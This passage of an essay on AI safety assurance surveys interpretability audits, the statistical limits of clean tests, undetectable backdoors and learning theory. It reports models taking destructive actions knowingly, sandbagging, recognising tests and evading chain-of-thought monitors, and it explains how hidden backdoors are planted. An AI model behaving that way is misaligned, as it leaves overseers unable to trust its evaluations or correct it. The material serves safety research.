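Internal analysis can also help explain bad behaviour that testers have already seen. According to hugobowne's summary in *White-Box Interpretability*, Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder on Claude Mythos Preview and estimated which features influenced the model's actions. The features had labels such as "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". In June 2026, Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Mythos 5 (the document on testing released with a model) that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive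 actions to achieve a user's goal. Internal analysis indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive.

This is useful because a model that breaks rules by mistake needs a different remedy from one that breaks them knowingly. But the evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a feature labelled "guilt" might respond to any scene of wrongdoing. Anthropic released the model.

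None of these internal findings stopped a release. When Anthropic became more pessimistic, it was because of observed behaviour. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raises its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, and attributes the change to incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 keeps the rating at low. The card for Mythos 5.2 does the same, according to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, which tentatively agrees with the rating. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, also because of its behaviour in tests.

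Internal analysis may still affect decisions indirectly, by showing how far to trust behavioural tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses the company's alignment assessment to support its claim that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is very unlikely. The report also lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. If they do, the assessment is weaker evidence than it appears, and suppressing the models' internal representations of being tested is one of the few ways to find out how much weaker.

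Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi reports that OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of test awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic underestimated test awareness in that model. It adds that the AI systems that judged the model came largely from the same family, so they may agree with each other because they share its assumptions.

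Outside experts are beginning to get closer access to AI models. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations would work on site to evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. One of them, Goodfire, built the sparse autoencoders that the AuditBench researchers used.

### Planted and natural faults

A planted fault may be easier to find than a natural one. Researchers usually plant it with a short course of extra training on a narrow subject, and Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such training alters a small, readable set of representations. A fault that developed over the whole of training could be more diffuse. Taylor and colleagues warn that abilities locked behind a password may be easier to elicit than those a model hides by sandbagging to achieve its own goals.

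A planted fault could also be harder to find than one that arises on its own. The red team in the sandbagging game trained its models directly to underperform, so the models didn't need to reason about doing it, and reading their chain of thought would have been useless. A model that decided for itself to sandbag might have to work out how in writing, where a monitor could see it. But it could also adapt to the auditor's methods, which a model acting only on a trained habit can't do.

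The auditors' situation is also artificial. They know that someone has probably planted a fault, which made the blue team suspicious of honest models. In AuditBench, a judge who knows the answer picks the correct guess out of ten. An auditor with ten suspicions about a new model would have to investigate them all and might find that none was right.

Faults can be planted in many different ways, as in AuditBench. The average success rate there ranged from 51.3% on the easiest group of models to 22.2% on the hardest, although every group had the same 14 behaviours. A tool's success on faults planted in one way is therefore weak evidence that it will find faults planted in another. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that testing on a variety of models still doesn't show which group a future model will resemble.

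The games are also more informative when auditors fail than when they succeed. If planted faults are easier to find than natural ones, a method that misses the planted faults will probably miss the natural ones too. Internal tools did poorly on AuditBench's hardest models, which is reassuring only if natural faults turn out to be easier to find than the ones planted in those models.

Researchers can avoid the objection by studying behaviour that nobody planted. CHIVE, an automated system that Anthropic describes on its alignment blog, searches for unexpected behaviour in language models. It tests explanations for that behaviour by editing the prompt and watching what changes. Other agents try to predict the results of these edits. Agents with tools that read activations predicted no better than agents that only read the transcript.

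This counts against the hope that internal tools do badly only because planted faults are unnatural. It isn't conclusive, because predicting the effect of an edited prompt is a different task from discovering a hidden goal. Sonnet 4.5's test awareness was not planted either, and in that case an internal method revealed what the model's behaviour had not shown. But the researchers already suspected that the model recognised its tests, and they knew which representation to look for.

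## Whether analysis can show that a danger is absent

An auditor looking for test awareness in a model only has to find it once. To show that a model will never sabotage a safety monitor, an auditor has to establish something about every input the model could receive, or about every mechanism it contains. Tools that are good at finding faults may therefore be of little use for ruling them out.

### How much clean tests prove

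Suppose a system fails each test with probability p, independently of the other tests. It then passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the largest p that a clean run leaves open is the one at which such a run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who claimed their operations had no complications. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without a serious injury can say only that the risk is probably below 1%.

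The most commonly quoted safety requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. To show this through flight time alone, an operator would need about three billion hours without such a failure, or 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. The requirement isn't excessive, because a critical system that meets it still has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, according to an estimate cited by Littlewood and Strigini (1993) in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*.

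They also give a rule for someone who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for t₀ hours without failing. The chance that it survives a further t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000 without one, but only about a 0.1% chance of another million. Any greater confidence has to come from something other than the test.

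Running many copies at once helps less than one might expect. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system that fails once in a billion ten-hour missions. With 10,000 copies being tested at once, the first failure would take about 114 years to appear.

AI developers are better off here, because they can run a language model far more often than anyone can fly an aircraft. Butler and Finelli allow for such cases. If a system receives one input a month in use and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the same calculation gives 16 days of testing. Three billion test conversations would be expensive but possible. Someone would have to judge every answer, though, and testers would learn almost nothing about real use if the model recognised the tests. Even a true failure rate of one in a billion may be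 too high for a popular model, since a billion conversations a day would then produce about one failure a day.

### Why engineers turned to the design

Finding and fixing faults doesn't remove the problem. The faults that cause frequent errors come to light first, so those that remain rarely cause errors. Littlewood and Strigini mention data from some large computer systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

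Engineers therefore rely on what they know about how a product works. They use design methods whose theory is well understood, keep designs simple and change proven ones gradually. They also build in a margin, so that a beam meant to carry nine tonnes can carry twelve. Littlewood and Strigini explain why these methods give weaker assurance for software. A beam that holds twelve tonnes will hold nine, but a program that handles one input correctly may fail on a very similar one. Its failures come from unusual combinations of events, so testers may have no load to increase until it breaks.

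A good record is also weaker evidence than it seems. If a developer's methods have succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about them, the chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a developer whose ten models so far were all safe, that is 11/12, or about 92%. The formula assumes that the next model is like the previous ones, which is doubtful if the new model can do things they couldn't.

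Engineers also cannot reach very high reliability just by combining separate programs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli also give a hypothetical case in which separate versions look independent through 100 years of testing, but joint failures make the system hundreds of times less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently. A developer that multiplies the miss rates of its probe, behavioural test and monitor could overestimate their combined reliability in the same way.

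Proofs don't rely on sampling, but they apply only to a formal description of a product and its surroundings. Guarantees relative to a written world-model have the same limitation. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might eventually give nearly complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems yet existed.

Certifiers have mostly stopped requiring a numerical failure rate for software. The requirement for airliners excluded software faults. The aviation guidance that Littlewood and Strigini quote recommends good practice but sets no failure rate, because no available method could justify one. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. British nuclear guidelines instead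 told engineers never to assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, which encourages them to add separate safety mechanisms.

The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommends that developers state exactly what they claim, since no system is dependable in every respect. An AI developer can do this by stating which danger it has excluded and under what conditions of use. Supporting the claim is harder because a learned model has no design to consult, and interpretability is partly an attempt to recover one after training.

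### What a clean scan is worth

Suppose 10% of models are dangerous, and a tool catches 90% of the dangerous ones and clears 95% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous, and the tool clears 10 of them. It also clears 855 of the 900 safe models. So 10 of the 865 cleared models, or about 1.2%, are dangerous.

That is a large improvement on 10%, but it depends on the tool working as well on the models that matter as it did in tests. The next table changes only the share of dangerous models that the tool catches.

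| Dangerous models caught | Dangerous models cleared, out of 100 | Chance that a cleared model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 1.2% |
| 50% | 50 | 5.5% |
| 10% | 90 | 9.5% |
| None | 100 | 10.5% |

In the last row, a clean result is slightly bad news, because the only models the tool rejects are safe ones.

The 90% has to come from tests on models with known faults, and the 3/n rule applies to those tests too. A tool that found the fault in all 56 AuditBench models might still miss about 5% of similar models. Even that figure is too favourable, because the 56 models have only 14 behaviours between them and aren't independent. If a regulator wanted a cleared model to have only a one-in-a-million chance of being dangerous, the tool could miss no more than about one dangerous model in 117,000. Demonstrating this would require testing the tool on some 350,000 flawed models without a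 miss. The 10% is also invented, and nobody knows the real figure.

Training a model against the tool also makes the tool's record out of date, because the model may stop showing the signs that the tool detects but remain dangerous.

### Flaws that nobody can feasibly detect

Better tools could catch more flaws, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that no practical tool can detect some of them. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a network to approve or refuse loans. The company plants a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key turn a refusal into an approval by changing the application very slightly. The network is as accurate on ordinary applications as one without a backdoor, so the bank's tests don't reveal the backdoor.

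If the bank can only submit applications and read the decisions, a dishonest company can plant a backdoor in any model. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one application on which the altered network and the original disagree. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that, in two simple kinds of network, the backdoor stays hidden even if the bank has all the parameters and the training data. To plant this kind of backdoor, the company follows the normal training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers the procedure uses.

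Both results rely on the standard cryptographic assumption that no efficient method can solve certain mathematical problems. The backdoor is still in the parameters, and a computer with unlimited time could find it.

An inspector who certifies finished networks must approve clean and altered ones about equally often, since otherwise the inspection would distinguish them. An inspector who almost never approves an altered network therefore has to reject almost all the clean ones. The result covers every efficient method of inspection, including interpretability methods that nobody has invented yet.

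The proof requires a trainer who wants to hide a flaw and knows how to. Ordinary training only adjusts parameters to reduce errors, so the theorem doesn't show that it produces such flaws. The stronger result covers only networks much simpler than language models, and the bank could defeat that method by supplying the random numbers itself. The theorem is therefore a serious obstacle for an outsider who receives a finished model from someone untrustworthy. It is a much smaller one for a developer examining a model it trained itself, unless the developer left the training to an AI system it had no reason to trust.

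Later work suggests that hiding a flaw this well requires more control than many attackers have. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. If the attacker's examples are enough to teach the model a secret trigger rule, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn the rule by repeating the training. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In these tests, the attacker could plant only rules that the defender could also recover.

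But the defender needs examples of the trigger, which they may not have. Christiano, for example, imagines a model that misbehaves when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048. Anyone with a few such inputs could probably work out the rule, but no auditor has even one. Kaneko also notes that recovering a rule is a different problem from detecting a backdoor, and the proof concerns only recovery.

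### Estimating rare outputs from the parameters

The Alignment Research Center, which devised the SmartVault, is working on a way to estimate the probability of an output that has never occurred. The method would use the network's parameters, so it would not depend on the output appearing in a test.

For a single neuron, the calculation is easy. Suppose the neuron adds 3 times one input to 4 times another, and each input varies independently along a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The sum then follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of

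√(3² + 4²) = 5

It exceeds 25 with a probability of about 3 in 10 million. A tester would have to try about 3.5 million random inputs to expect to see this once, while the calculation needs none.

In a network with several layers, the ReLUs distort the bell curve, and neurons in later layers depend on each other because they share inputs. The Alignment Research Center's method starts with bell curves and tracks the most important departures from them, layer by layer. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports the center's latest results, on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each. The method sometimes matched the accuracy of random testing with less than a hundredth of the computation. Using about as much computation as N test runs, it sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/N to within 30%. Events that rare would almost certainly not occur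 in N runs.

These networks had random parameters and had learned nothing. Training creates particular dependencies between neurons, and the method can't yet identify which of them to track. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) mentions some progress on trained networks with two layers. But the center's *AlgZoo* says that matching random testing on most of a set of larger toy models, one of which has just 432 parameters, would be a major breakthrough. The center's executive director calls the programme an ambitious bet in *Returning to ARC*, which seems fair.

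The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* explains how the method might eventually handle trained networks. Developers would watch the training and record each new piece of structure as it formed, and the estimator would use these records. The article argues that this is necessary because most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's parameters were scrambled like that, nobody could analyse them afterwards. Watching the training wouldn't expose the bank's backdoor, which remains undetectable even if the company reveals its random numbers, but a developer that chooses its own random numbers honestly doesn't have that problem.

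To judge whether a system is safe, the center would also need a mathematical definition of catastrophe and a description of the inputs the system will receive. It has done little work on either. The estimates would have to stay accurate after developers trained the model to lower them, because the plan is to use them in training.

A worst-case guarantee would require still more. The method assumes that unexplained influences are unrelated unless there is reason to think otherwise. This lets it go further than compact proofs, which have to allow for all errors adding up in the same direction, but the result is an estimate that can be wrong without warning. The center would have to prove a limit on the error for the particular network, not just for typical ones, and cover any input an opponent might choose. The model that misbehaves only when given the factors of RSA-2048 has almost no chance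 of misbehaving on a realistic distribution of user inputs. An accurate estimate of that chance would be close to zero, but the model would still misbehave if somebody supplied the factors.

### Predicting what training will produce

A developer could try to show that training was unlikely to produce a dangerous network, instead of analysing the finished network. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues argue in *You Are What You Eat* (2025) that this requires a theory of how data shape a network's internal structure, and how that structure determines its behaviour in new situations. Two networks that do equally well on the training data can behave differently elsewhere, like the two reporters in the vault.

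They draw on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed. It concerns Bayesian learning, which gives each possible solution a probability based on the data. For a large number of examples n, the theory gives each solution an approximate score, and the solution with the lower score is more probable:

score = n × L + λ × ln n

L is the average error per example. The number λ measures the solution's complexity and is lower if many nearby parameter settings work almost equally well.

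Suppose the solution the developers want has a λ 5 higher than a crude shortcut's, but an average error 0.001 lower. The table shows how much each difference contributes to the scores.

| Examples n | Shortcut's penalty for error | Shortcut's advantage in simplicity | More probable solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 46 | Shortcut |
| 50,000 | 50 | 54 | Shortcut |
| 100,000 | 100 | 58 | Intended |

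Learning favours the shortcut until there are about 54,500 examples, even though the intended solution fits the data better. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues think that alignment training may have this problem, because human values are complicated and a simple rule might agree with them on most of the training examples. With enough data, learning favours the intended solution, but only if that solution has the lower error. A deceptive model that behaves perfectly during training has the same error as the intended solution, so which of the two learning favours depends only on their complexity.

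Some evidence suggests that ordinary training behaves like this. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite a study in which small transformers first approached a simple, general solution and later moved to a more complex one that memorised the data. But most of the theory's results concern Bayesian learning, and the algorithms that train real networks don't necessarily find the most probable solution.

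To get a worst-case guarantee from this approach, researchers would need a version of the theory that covers the training algorithms developers use. They would also have to calculate λ for every dangerous solution that fits the data, including those nobody has thought of, and show that training can't reach any of them. Showing that training is unlikely to reach them would not be enough for a worst-case guarantee, although it might be enough for a regulator. Researchers would also need to know how the solution that training finds behaves on inputs unlike the training data.

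Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues accept that we may be unable to understand AI as deeply as safety requires, but they think it is worth trying. They compare AI to steam engines, which engineers at first improved mostly by trial and error. As pressures and temperatures rose, people died in accidents, and building safe engines came to require a theory of heat. A theory of AI would be harder to develop for reinforcement learning, because the model's actions affect what data it learns from. The developer can't specify all of that data in advance, so predicting anything about the finished model would require predicting how it behaves during training.
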